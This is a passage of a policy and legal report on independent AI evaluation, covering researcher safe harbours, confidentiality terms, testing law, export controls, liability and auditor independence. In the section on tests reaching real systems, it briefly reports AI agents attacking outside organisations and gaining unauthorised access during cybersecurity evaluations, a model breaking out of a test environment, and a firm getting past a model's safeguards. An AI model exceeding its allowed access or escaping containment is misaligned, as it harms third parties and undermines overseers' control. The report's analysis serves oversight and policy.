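The decision did not make AI research unlawful. An evaluator that only sends questions to a model faces little risk under this part of copyright law. One that bypasses access controls to inspect protected software would need to rely on the security exemption. Researchers can request an exemption again in the round that ends in 2027.

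### Safe harbours for good-faith research

A developer could remove much of this uncertainty by promising not to punish responsible researchers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes two such promises. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would not sue over good-faith evaluation in the public interest, provided the researcher followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, the developer would not close the researcher's account for that work.

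A technical safe harbour, which protects researchers from losing access to the model, matters as much as a legal one, because a promise not to sue is of limited use to a researcher who has been locked out. The technical safe harbour is harder to run because a criminal caught producing dangerous content can claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that developers could let trusted organisations such as universities vouch for researchers, or give banned researchers a transparent way to appeal.

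The most important condition, in their view, was that the company's own staff should not have "sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Meta and Anthropic both had policies that gave them this discretion at the time. Such a policy would let a company embarrassed by a finding withdraw the researcher's protection after publication.

In 2025 Longpre and a larger group followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which set out how researchers should report flaws. It proposed standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. A shared system would help because a weakness in one model often appears in others, so a researcher who tells only one developer may leave users of competing models at risk.

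*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models, the general-purpose models that many AI products are built on, offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. IBM (2025) published a safe harbour policy the same month, but it defines good-faith research as work on "a security flaw or vulnerability", so a study of whether an IBM model discriminates against job applicants would not clearly qualify.

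HackerOne (2026), which runs a platform where companies pay researchers for reporting bugs, launched a safe harbour for AI research in January. According to CyberScoop, it covers AI safety and unintended model behaviour as well as security. Companies on the platform can therefore offer AI researchers a safe harbour separate from the one for traditional security researchers. However, the AI safe harbour protects researchers only from companies that have adopted it.

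A clear statement can also help when a tester sees personal information by accident. HackerOne notes that some privacy laws do not define exactly what counts as a reportable data breach. If the company authorised the research in advance, it is easier to argue that the tester's access was a security check, not a breach.

A company's safe harbour cannot protect an evaluator from prosecutors or other businesses. If a test of one developer's model damages a cloud provider's servers, the developer's safe harbour does not stop the cloud provider from suing.

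### Confidentiality agreements

Evaluators usually have to sign a confidentiality agreement to get access to an unreleased model or internal documents about one. Developers have good reasons to ask for this, since a leak could help competitors or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. But the agreement can also let the developer influence what the public learns.

METR disclosed when it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI had a right to approve the post. This is the strongest of three rights over publication that an agreement can give a developer:

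- a right to comment, which lets the developer see a draft and suggest changes that the evaluator may reject
- a right to remove confidential information, which does not extend to the evaluator's opinions
- a right of approval, which lets the developer stop publication altogether.

An evaluator might find that a safeguard fails in one test out of five. If the developer has only a right to comment, it can argue that the test was unrealistic, but the evaluator can still publish the figure. If the developer has a right to remove confidential information, whether it can remove the figure depends on how the contract defines that information. The developer can't remove the failure rate if the definition covers only what it supplied, but if the definition includes "test results", it can delete the central finding even without a formal right of approval.

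If the evaluator publishes without permission, the developer can sue for breach of contract or for revealing trade secrets. US judges rarely block publication in advance, but they are more willing to when the publisher has agreed to keep something secret. Most confidentiality agreements exclude information that was already public or that the evaluator found independently. They normally let the evaluator comply with a subpoena.

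Federal trade secret law protects a person who shares trade secrets in confidence with a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A METR researcher who found evidence of fraud in a developer's files could therefore take it to a prosecutor without liability under trade secret law. The protection does not cover giving the same documents to a newspaper, and it would not help much with a dangerous finding that involved no violation.

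A developer unhappy with a lawful report can also stop inviting its author, and it would be difficult to prove that the report was the reason. Researchers vetted under the EU's Digital Services Act have more protection, because the regulator that vets them also decides on their access to a platform's data.

### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

Evaluators often test whether a model will produce harmful material, then keep the output as evidence. They cannot lawfully do this with child sexual abuse imagery, because making or possessing it is a crime even if it is entirely computer-generated, and the test would produce it if the model's safeguards failed.

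Developers and child protection organisations therefore cannot test models directly for this risk and have had to use "indirect and imperfect methods", according to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) says that companies are either legally blocked from testing for this material or face significant legal risk if they do, so they cannot check whether their safeguards work.

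The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse imagery, identified 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. That was 26,385% more than in 2024, which implies that it found about 13 that year.

In November 2025 Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, introduced amendments to create a defence for authorised testers, as Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records. They became sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which came into force on 29 June 2026. The process has three steps:

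1. The Secretary of State writes regulations that create the defence. Both Houses of Parliament must approve them, and the minister must consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular organisations and may attach conditions.
3. An authorised organisation can use the defence for tests of whether a technology was made, or could be used, to create prohibited material. The defence applies only to offences listed in the Act, which also include some involving extreme pornography and intimate images of adults.

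The Act does not authorise anyone by itself. Until an organisation has its authorisation, it faces the same criminal law as everyone else.

The government expects to authorise only a small number of organisations. Its announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation. AISI and the Home Office will consult industry, child safety groups, police and academics on the conditions, which should prevent leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

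The regulations may require testers to pay fees, and may let the Secretary of State change, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. They may also make breaking a condition of an authorisation a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament does not vote on individual authorisations. Section 111 provides no appeal against a refusal or withdrawal, though the regulations could add one.

Such broad ministerial control is easier to justify here than for most AI testing, because a careless tester could put new abuse images into circulation. But it also means an evaluator critical of the government might need a minister's permission to do this work.

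The same Act creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI system designed to generate such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. The government says it is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse, not at mainstream developers. An evaluator that obtained one of these systems to study it would still possess it, and managers who agreed to this could be personally liable. Preventing or investigating crime is a defence, but the accused has to prove it, so an authorisation would be much safer.

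A British authorisation does not affect foreign law, so a London tester that stored its results on a server in the United States could commit an offence under American law.

### Export controls on models and staff

Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive goods, software and technical information to foreign countries or people. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. An evaluator in California could therefore need a licence before showing the technology to a Canadian researcher in its own office.

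The US government first used these powers against particular frontier models in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice that one company needs a licence for a named item. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

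Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. Any evaluator using them through an ordinary account would have lost access, even if all its staff were American. The department withdrew the controls after a security review with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

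The government acted after another company reported getting past Mythos's safeguards. Anthropic called the issue narrow, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Hoefer (2026) writes in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* that at least one security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. If a report like this can lead to a model being withdrawn from the market, developers have more reason to control what evaluators publish.

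Hoefer also argues that export rules fit AI models awkwardly. The rules were designed for separate transfers, such as sending a file, but an online model answers questions continuously. It is unclear whether the export is the model's weights, each answer or the underlying capability. He warns that individual letters could gradually become general policy without public consultation.

If such controls return, they will be particularly hard on small evaluators with international teams. An evaluator with ten researchers, four of them foreign nationals without a licence, would have to keep those four away from the model, its restricted documentation and possibly some of the results. If one of the four were its only specialist in biological risks, it might have to drop that part of the evaluation. It would also have to stop sharing controlled material with any office abroad.

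US export rules generally do not cover published information or fundamental research that scientists are free to publish. A developer can check a paper for its own secrets without affecting this exclusion. But if the developer has a wider right to approve the findings, the work may no longer count as fundamental research. An evaluator should therefore consider export rules before signing a confidentiality agreement.

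Governments can also restrict access to models informally. In September 2026, press reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. In a letter that month, AISI cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), *The Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request.

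Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He said a country that relied on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access more widely. AISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, so it could not have forced developers to ignore the White House.

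### Nuclear secrecy

Under the US Atomic Energy Act, information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. This applies even if the information has no secrecy stamp and didn't come from a government laboratory, so the Act might cover a sufficiently accurate answer from an AI model.

An evaluator without security clearance has trouble testing a model for nuclear risks because the information needed to check the model's detailed answers is secret. A specialist with clearance could check the answers but could not publicly confirm that they were right. Since 2024, Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to test its models for these risks. The public can learn the general conclusion of this work but cannot examine the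 evidence.

The government has used the Act to try to stop publication, though not by an AI evaluator. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although the article's author said he had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. Courts might now protect the press more, but few evaluators would risk prosecution to test this. An evaluator that receives an alarming answer about nuclear weapons should not share it further and should ask a specialist lawyer how to report it.

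### When a test reaches real systems

Cybersecurity tests normally take place in a closed environment, but in 2026 several reached the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Irregular, an evaluation company formerly called Pattern Labs, was involved in some of the year's incidents, which raises the question of whether the evaluator or the developer should pay for the damage.

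FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson places responsibility for the conduct of AI agents on the developers who instruct them. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he rejected descriptions of agents that "break loose" with desires of their own, according to CNA's *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*. He also suggested that the FTC could use its existing powers over companies that fail to disclose data breaches.

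Ferguson was giving his opinion, not announcing a rule. His reasoning depends on who gave the instructions, and in an outside evaluation that is often the evaluator. Applied consistently, it would make a developer responsible when its own staff set the task, and could make an evaluator responsible when the evaluator did. In many tests, the evaluator writes the task and the developer supplies the model and computers, so both might share responsibility.

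The FTC can already act against a developer for unfair or deceptive practices, such as overstating how well its safeguards work. A court might also apply product liability law, which can hold a manufacturer responsible for a dangerously defective product without proof of carelessness. National Law Review's *Rogue AI Agents Probed* points out that courts would first have to decide whether an AI agent is a product or a service. They would also have to decide what counts as a defect in software designed to act on its own.

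An evaluator is more likely to face a negligence claim. The injured organisation would have to show that the evaluator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. The FTC generally cannot sue a genuine charity such as METR, but METR could still face a private negligence claim. How responsibility would probably be divided depends on what went wrong.

| Cause of the harm | Developer | Evaluator |
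|---|---|---|
| The evaluator accidentally leaves a test computer connected to the internet | May be liable if it approved the set-up or supplied a defective model | Probably negligent |
| The developer supplies a network that it wrongly says is isolated | Probably negligent | Less exposed if it was reasonable to trust the developer |
| The model breaks out of a well-designed test environment | May face a product liability claim or FTC action | Less exposed if it monitored the test properly |
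| Staff see the agent attacking a real system and let it continue | Liable if its staff could have stopped the test | Liable if its staff could have stopped the test |

These are applications of general US legal principles, not the results of decided AI cases.

Hacking laws are poorly suited to accidents of this kind. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intentional access, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that such laws are badly equipped to deal with agents (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). An evaluator that believed its agent was attacking a simulated company would have a strong argument that it did not intend to access a real company's systems. The argument would fail if its staff noticed the mistake and continued the test.

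Privacy law may also require the evaluator to secure or delete any customer records the agent collected, while investigators may need the test logs as evidence. The evaluator can reduce this conflict by sealing the logs, limiting who can open them and agreeing with the affected organisation on what to delete.

### Insurance and indemnities

Small evaluators could not pay for a serious incident themselves. Suppose a test disables a company's systems and causes $3 million of damage, and a court divides the blame equally. The evaluator owes $1.5 million, and a contract that made each side responsible for its own mistakes would leave that share unchanged. But if the contract requires the evaluator to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover the developer's losses as well, it could owe the full $3 million.

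Insurance can cover part of this cost, but an evaluator may need more than one policy. Professional liability insurance covers mistakes in the evaluator's work for clients. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and may cover claims by outsiders. General business insurance often excludes damage to data, and since January 2026 US insurers have had standard wording for excluding harm from generative AI altogether.

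Policies also commonly exclude deliberate or criminal acts. An evaluator that attacks computer systems as part of its work should therefore ask its insurer to confirm in writing that authorised security testing is covered, and to state whether this includes an agent that leaves the test environment. If the evaluator in the example had to pay the first $50,000 and its insurer paid the next $1 million, the evaluator would still pay $500,000 of its $1.5 million share.

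The policy may also require the evaluator to report an incident promptly, so the evaluator's confidentiality agreement with the developer must allow it to tell the insurer. An evaluator that waits for the developer's permission could lose its cover. Some may be unable to get cover at all, as the Midas Project reported was the case for it after OpenAI subpoenaed it.

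## Safeguards for independence from developers, funders and governments

An evaluator that follows every law on testing can still publish an unreliable report if the people who control its money, access or staff prefer a particular result. Conflict-of-interest rules limit influence from developers and funders but give little protection from governments, which write and apply the rules.

### Independence rules in four laws

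California and the European Union each have two laws that require auditors to be independent, but all four define independence differently. The entries for AB 1405 follow the legislature's summary on CalMatters, and those for SB 813 follow the enacted text on GovBuddy.

| Issue | AB 1405 | SB 813 | EU AI Act, Article 31 | Digital Services Act, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | The general conflict rule would probably bar a fee that depends on the result | Market-rate fees allowed, but payment can't depend on the result | No specific rule on fees | Platform pays, but the fee can't depend on the result |
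| Financial ties | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Auditor must manage conflicts so that financial relationships don't affect its judgment | Independence from the developer, its competitors and others with an economic interest in the system | No conflicts of interest with the platform or connected companies |
| Prior employment | No employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | General conflict rule only | General duty of independence only | General conflict rule only |
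| Self-review | General rule on business ties | No operational or management dependence on the assessed company | No direct part in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI, and no conflicting consultancy | No related non-audit services for 12 months before or after the audit |
| Rotation | None in the official summary | None | None | At most ten consecutive years with one platform |
| Later employment | No seeking or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit | None | None | None for individual staff |

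SB 813 only lists what California's agency must consider when it writes its criteria, so the final rules could be stricter.

A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, and an honest auditor loses almost nothing by it. But a flat fee still creates pressure if the developer decides each year whether to rehire the auditor. Evaluators disagree about whether to take fees at all. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, whereas Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly paid. Taking fees makes it easier for an evaluator to expand without donors, but the evaluator then depends on customers it could lose.

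Rules on financial ties mainly concern shares. An auditor's employee with $200,000 of shares in a developer would lose $20,000 if a critical report cut the share price by 10%. Selling the shares would remove this conflict, but shares in an unlisted company can be hard to sell, and many AI specialists have received part of their pay in such shares.

Auditors who used to work for a developer may feel loyal to old colleagues or have to judge their own work, but they also know where the records are and which safety claims deserve suspicion. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with developers for staff because the safety arguments it checks depend increasingly on details of how developers train their models. A long ban on auditing a former employer would exclude the best-informed people from the audit.

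Self-review is a problem whenever an evaluator both advises and audits. An evaluator that helped a developer design a safety test and later audited that test would be reviewing its own work. METR has a mild version of this problem. According to METR, it prototyped the idea of tying safeguards to a model's measured capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. Promoting a general idea is much less of a conflict than writing one company's policy, but under strict rules evaluators would have to choose between advising developers and auditing them.

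Rotation prevents an auditor from becoming too comfortable with a client, but each new team must learn the developer's systems from the beginning. The ten-year limit in the Digital Services Act is so long that it would not yet have forced most frontier developers to change auditors.

Limits on later employment stop auditors from being lenient with a company they hope to join. They also protect confidential information. The accounting firm KPMG hired people from the US audit regulator and obtained secret lists of the financial audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An earlier draft of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Legislators replaced both bans with the looser rules in the table.

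A developer can also try to buy an evaluator outright. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before choosing it as an assessor, according to a report in *The Information* that thezvi recounts. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. An evaluator whose owners hope for such an offer has a strong reason to please the developer, yet none of the four laws specifically addresses takeovers.

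Together, these rules could leave a developer with nobody to hire, even though each is reasonable on its own. Suppose only five evaluators can test a new model for sabotage. One advised the developer on its safeguards last year, another has a lead researcher who recently worked for the developer, and a third sells it monitoring software. The other two may both be busy. A regulator could avoid this by excluding only the conflicted individuals from the audit team, not their whole organisation, and by requiring the report to disclose any remaining ties.

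### The dispute over METR's funding

METR became the subject of a public argument in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named it as an example of an evaluator that developers could embed in their companies. Bass (2026) replied in a post on X that METR depended financially on Anthropic's success. His argument has four steps:

1. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic shares now worth more than $7 billion into a foundation, Good Ventures.
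2. Good Ventures is the main source of money for the organisations that fund METR.
3. Many of those organisations would collapse if Anthropic did.
4. METR therefore can't afford to publish anything that would seriously harm Anthropic.

Bass concluded that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll".

The first step is partly documented. According to Protos, *Forbes* reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Moskovitz said the shares were entirely in their foundation and brought them no personal benefit. The stake's value is much less certain. *Forbes* estimated the stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic, which is $7.72 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, so Bass's figure of more than $7.7 billion appears to be the top of the range. The foundation's latest available tax filing lists $10.1 billion in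 assets but doesn't name Anthropic.

There is less public evidence for the second step. The supporters that METR names on its website include the Audacious Project, the Sijbrandij Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts. They don't include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the grant-making organisation that works closely with Good Ventures. But outsiders can't trace all of METR's funding, because METR also thanks "many others" and takes money from pooled funds, whose donors it doesn't list. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) also includes funding among the subjects covered by its confidentiality levels.

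Other ties between METR's supporters and Anthropic are easier to document. When Anthropic announced its first large funding round in 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt as participants. Tallinn is the main funder behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have brought METR donations, and Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. The announcement is not evidence of what Tallinn or Schmidt owns today, or that either has tried to influence METR.

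Steps three and four of Bass's argument are inference. He offers no message, grant condition or altered report showing that a funder influenced METR's findings. METR's $71 million in new commitments also makes it less vulnerable to the loss of any one donor, at least for now.

METR's team includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR, la organización que Anthropic propone para controlar* (2026). In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

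The third alleged link is free model access. METR says it uses significant amounts of this access for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A developer that withdrew it would therefore disrupt METR's research and engineering along with the evaluation of the developer's own models.

METR's stated policies address part of this. It refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction. As worded on its website, that ban doesn't cover outside investors or former employees who kept their shares. METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose the rest in its reports. No post METR had listed by 5 November 2026 mentions the allegation in its title, so these standing policies are the closest thing to a published reply.

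METR's published work gives some evidence that it doesn't protect Anthropic. METR found several new vulnerabilities when it tested Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, as it did at OpenAI in October. This doesn't rule out bias, since an evaluator could report fixable faults and stay quiet about worse ones. On the public evidence, METR has potential conflicts of interest that deserve fuller disclosure, but nobody has shown that they changed a result.

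### A hypothetical evaluator under the California rules

A hypothetical non-profit spends $10 million a year, takes no fees from developers, receives free model access and employs former developer staff. One of its donors holds shares in a developer that the non-profit wants to audit. The analysis below is only an interpretation of the statutory text.

AB 1405 applies to the non-profit only if it conducts a covered AI audit. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR stressed that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, because it had done informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements. A similar disclaimer would not settle whether the California law applies, because that depends on what the work assesses.

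The non-profit satisfies SB 813's payment rule by taking no fees, but its free access is harder to assess. Every auditor needs access to the model it is auditing, so that part can't be a conflict by itself. But if the non-profit also uses $2 million worth of the developer's free computing for unrelated research, an agency could reasonably call this operational dependence, which SB 813 directs it to consider, or a financial interest under AB 1405. The non-profit could reduce the problem by paying for its other research itself, or by getting the developer to commit the computing for a fixed period whatever the audit finds.

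The former staff need individual decisions:

- A researcher who left the developer three years ago and owns no shares could probably join the audit.
- One who left four months ago after helping to write the safety framework under audit should stay off the team.
- One who left two years ago but kept $500,000 of shares should sell them or stay off the team.

AB 1405 leaves unclear when one employee's conflict of interest counts as the whole organisation's. The agency could settle this in its regulations. Until it does, the safest approach is for the non-profit to keep conflicted staff away from the audit's planning, evidence and review, and to record that it has done so.

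The non-profit does not own the donor's shares, but AB 1405 also covers relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. The non-profit could afford to lose a gift of $300,000, which would be 3% of its budget, but losing a gift of $4 million, or 40%, could mean dismissing many staff. The larger gift would be hard to defend, especially if the donor sat on the board. Under SB 813, a designated non-profit would also have to disclose a new gift of that size in its annual report.

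The non-profit would probably qualify under both laws if it accepted the smaller gift and chose its staff carefully. If it accepted the larger gift, it might need to turn down the audit or find other donors first.

### Who selects, pays and dismisses the auditor

Independence rules are easier to follow when the audited company can't replace the auditor. The main arrangements differ in who holds that power.

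| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who can dismiss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer choice, as in Illinois | Developer | Developer | Developer, usually by not renewing |
| Assignment by a public body | The public body | The state or the developer | The public body |
| Pooled funding | An administrator or public body | Several developers or donors jointly | Whoever runs the pool |
| METR embedded at Anthropic | Anthropic, with METR's consent | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies equipment and office space | Anthropic, by ending access |
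| Assessors embedded at OpenAI | OpenAI, with their consent | Varies; Transluce takes no payment but OpenAI covers its computing | OpenAI, by ending access |
| White House accord | The company, on the developers' accounts | Not stated in those accounts | Not stated in those accounts |

The best evidence on these arrangements comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other teams to repeat some measurements. Under the normal system, auditors had often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true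 figure was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from assignment or pooled payment alone. It also relied on measurements that another team could easily repeat. An AI audit involves much more judgment, so a second team might honestly reach a different answer. Still, the result suggests that letting developers choose their auditors could seriously distort AI audits.

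A public body that assigns auditors can stop developers from choosing their own, but it can then favour evaluators that share the government's views. Random assignment from a list of qualified evaluators reduces both risks. It works badly when the list is short, because only one evaluator may understand biological risks, for example.

Pooled funding separates payment from the choice of auditor. If five developers each paid $2 million a year into a common fund, a developer that disliked a report could withdraw only a fifth of the money. A law could remove that threat by making the payments compulsory. Donors can also pool their gifts, which makes the recipient less dependent on each donor but may make it harder for the public to see where the money came from.

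### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Amodei pledged to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks. But those supervisors work for a public authority, and the banks can't remove them. Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check partly because Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

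On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR had begun to receive employee-level access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

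Anthropic is building three tiers of access for evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, the only evaluator in the third tier, also gets employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that Anthropic has defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, provided it doesn't reveal the removed information (Infobae, *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios*, 2026).

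These terms are better than the approval clause that METR accepted from OpenAI in June 2026. They followed negotiations in which both developers sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report cited by CNA. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers also allow private staff interviews and timely publication.

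Anthropic states in its post that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's team works in Anthropic's office on Anthropic's computers, which is a form of operational dependence, though it also keeps secret material secure. A stronger arrangement would guarantee access for a fixed period and let Anthropic end it early only for stated reasons, such as a serious leak.

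Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture has a separate commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, so it earns money from the product it would assess. The Digital Services Act's approach would bar Accenture from auditing matters related to services it had provided to Anthropic in the previous 12 months.

OpenAI made similar promises but has given its assessors less. Its arrangement with Apollo Research includes some useful protections. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. METR can set its own priorities, but only within one large training run.

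The main objection is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. OpenAI can also choose which employees Apollo speaks to, according to Mother Jones. Three former OpenAI safety researchers argued that the structure made it easy for the company to hide information. OpenAI had recently fired all three, ostensibly for sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. The dismissals may make current employees more cautious when answering an assessor's questions.

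Goodfire's work with OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. This is closer to consultancy than to an audit, and Goodfire would face a self-review problem if it later audited the same training methods.

### The White House accord and AVERI's proposals

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026 that includes a commitment to an external auditor. The Associated Press reported that it also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit described it as legally unenforceable. A company that dismissed its auditor after a bad report would risk embarrassment but no penalty under the accord.

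Developers also describe the commitment in different ways. Anthropic calls it a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators", while OpenAI has said it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI presents its four embedded assessments as part of meeting that commitment. If a short assessment of one subject counts, the accord requires much less than a regular audit of the whole company.

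The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) has a more detailed plan. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of frontier developers. It writes proposals and standards but does not conduct audits, so it avoids the risk of designing a market for its own services.

AVERI's paper *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can give outsiders. At the first level, auditors work for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. Higher levels require deeper access and more independent checking. At the fourth, the evidence would be strong enough to rule out deliberate deception by the company, so that rival governments could rely on it in a treaty. The paper recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier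 developers, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. The levels would help readers of an audit report judge how thorough the audit was, because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a two-day visit to a year inside the company.

The paper supports disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that discourage companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. It also suggests exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The waiting periods would be the hardest to introduce while there are so few specialists.

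Brundage has suggested that insurers, investors and large customers could demand audits even if the law does not. This would give an evaluator clients other than the developer, though a customer that needs a product quickly may also want a favourable report. AVERI also has potential conflicts of interest. *Fortune* reported at its launch that its donors included current and former employees of frontier developers, while METR's rule excludes money from current employees. These donations affect AVERI's work less than they would an auditor's, because AVERI doesn't judge individual companies.

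### Protection from governments

Private evaluators have some legal protection against officials who dislike their findings. Section 7217 of the Internal Revenue Code restricts political requests for tax audits, the First Amendment lets evaluators sue over retaliation, and AB 1405 requires notice before an auditor is removed from its registry. These protections mostly help after an official has targeted an evaluator. Other safeguards work earlier, by limiting a government's control over the body that approves or supervises auditors.

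The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) shows how well several of these safeguards work. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. It has no role in AI, but its job resembles the one California's Government Operations Agency will have.

**Fixed terms.** The PCAOB's five members serve staggered five-year terms, which should prevent one administration from appointing them all. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, appoints the members and at first could remove them only for good cause. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down that protection because the SEC's own members were also protected from removal by the president. The SEC can now remove PCAOB members at will.

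The terms have had little practical effect since then. The SEC replaced the whole board in 2017. In 2021 it removed the chairman and invited candidates for every seat. In July 2025 the chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of the SEC's new chairman. The SEC again sought candidates for all five seats and filled most of them with new members in early 2026. Each change came soon after a new president took office.

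**A protected budget.** Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so Congress doesn't vote on its funding each year. But the SEC must approve the budget. For 2026, the SEC approved about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before, and sharply reduced board members' pay. California's registry will have weaker protection. Auditors' fees will go into a separate fund, but the agency can spend the money only after the legislature appropriates it.

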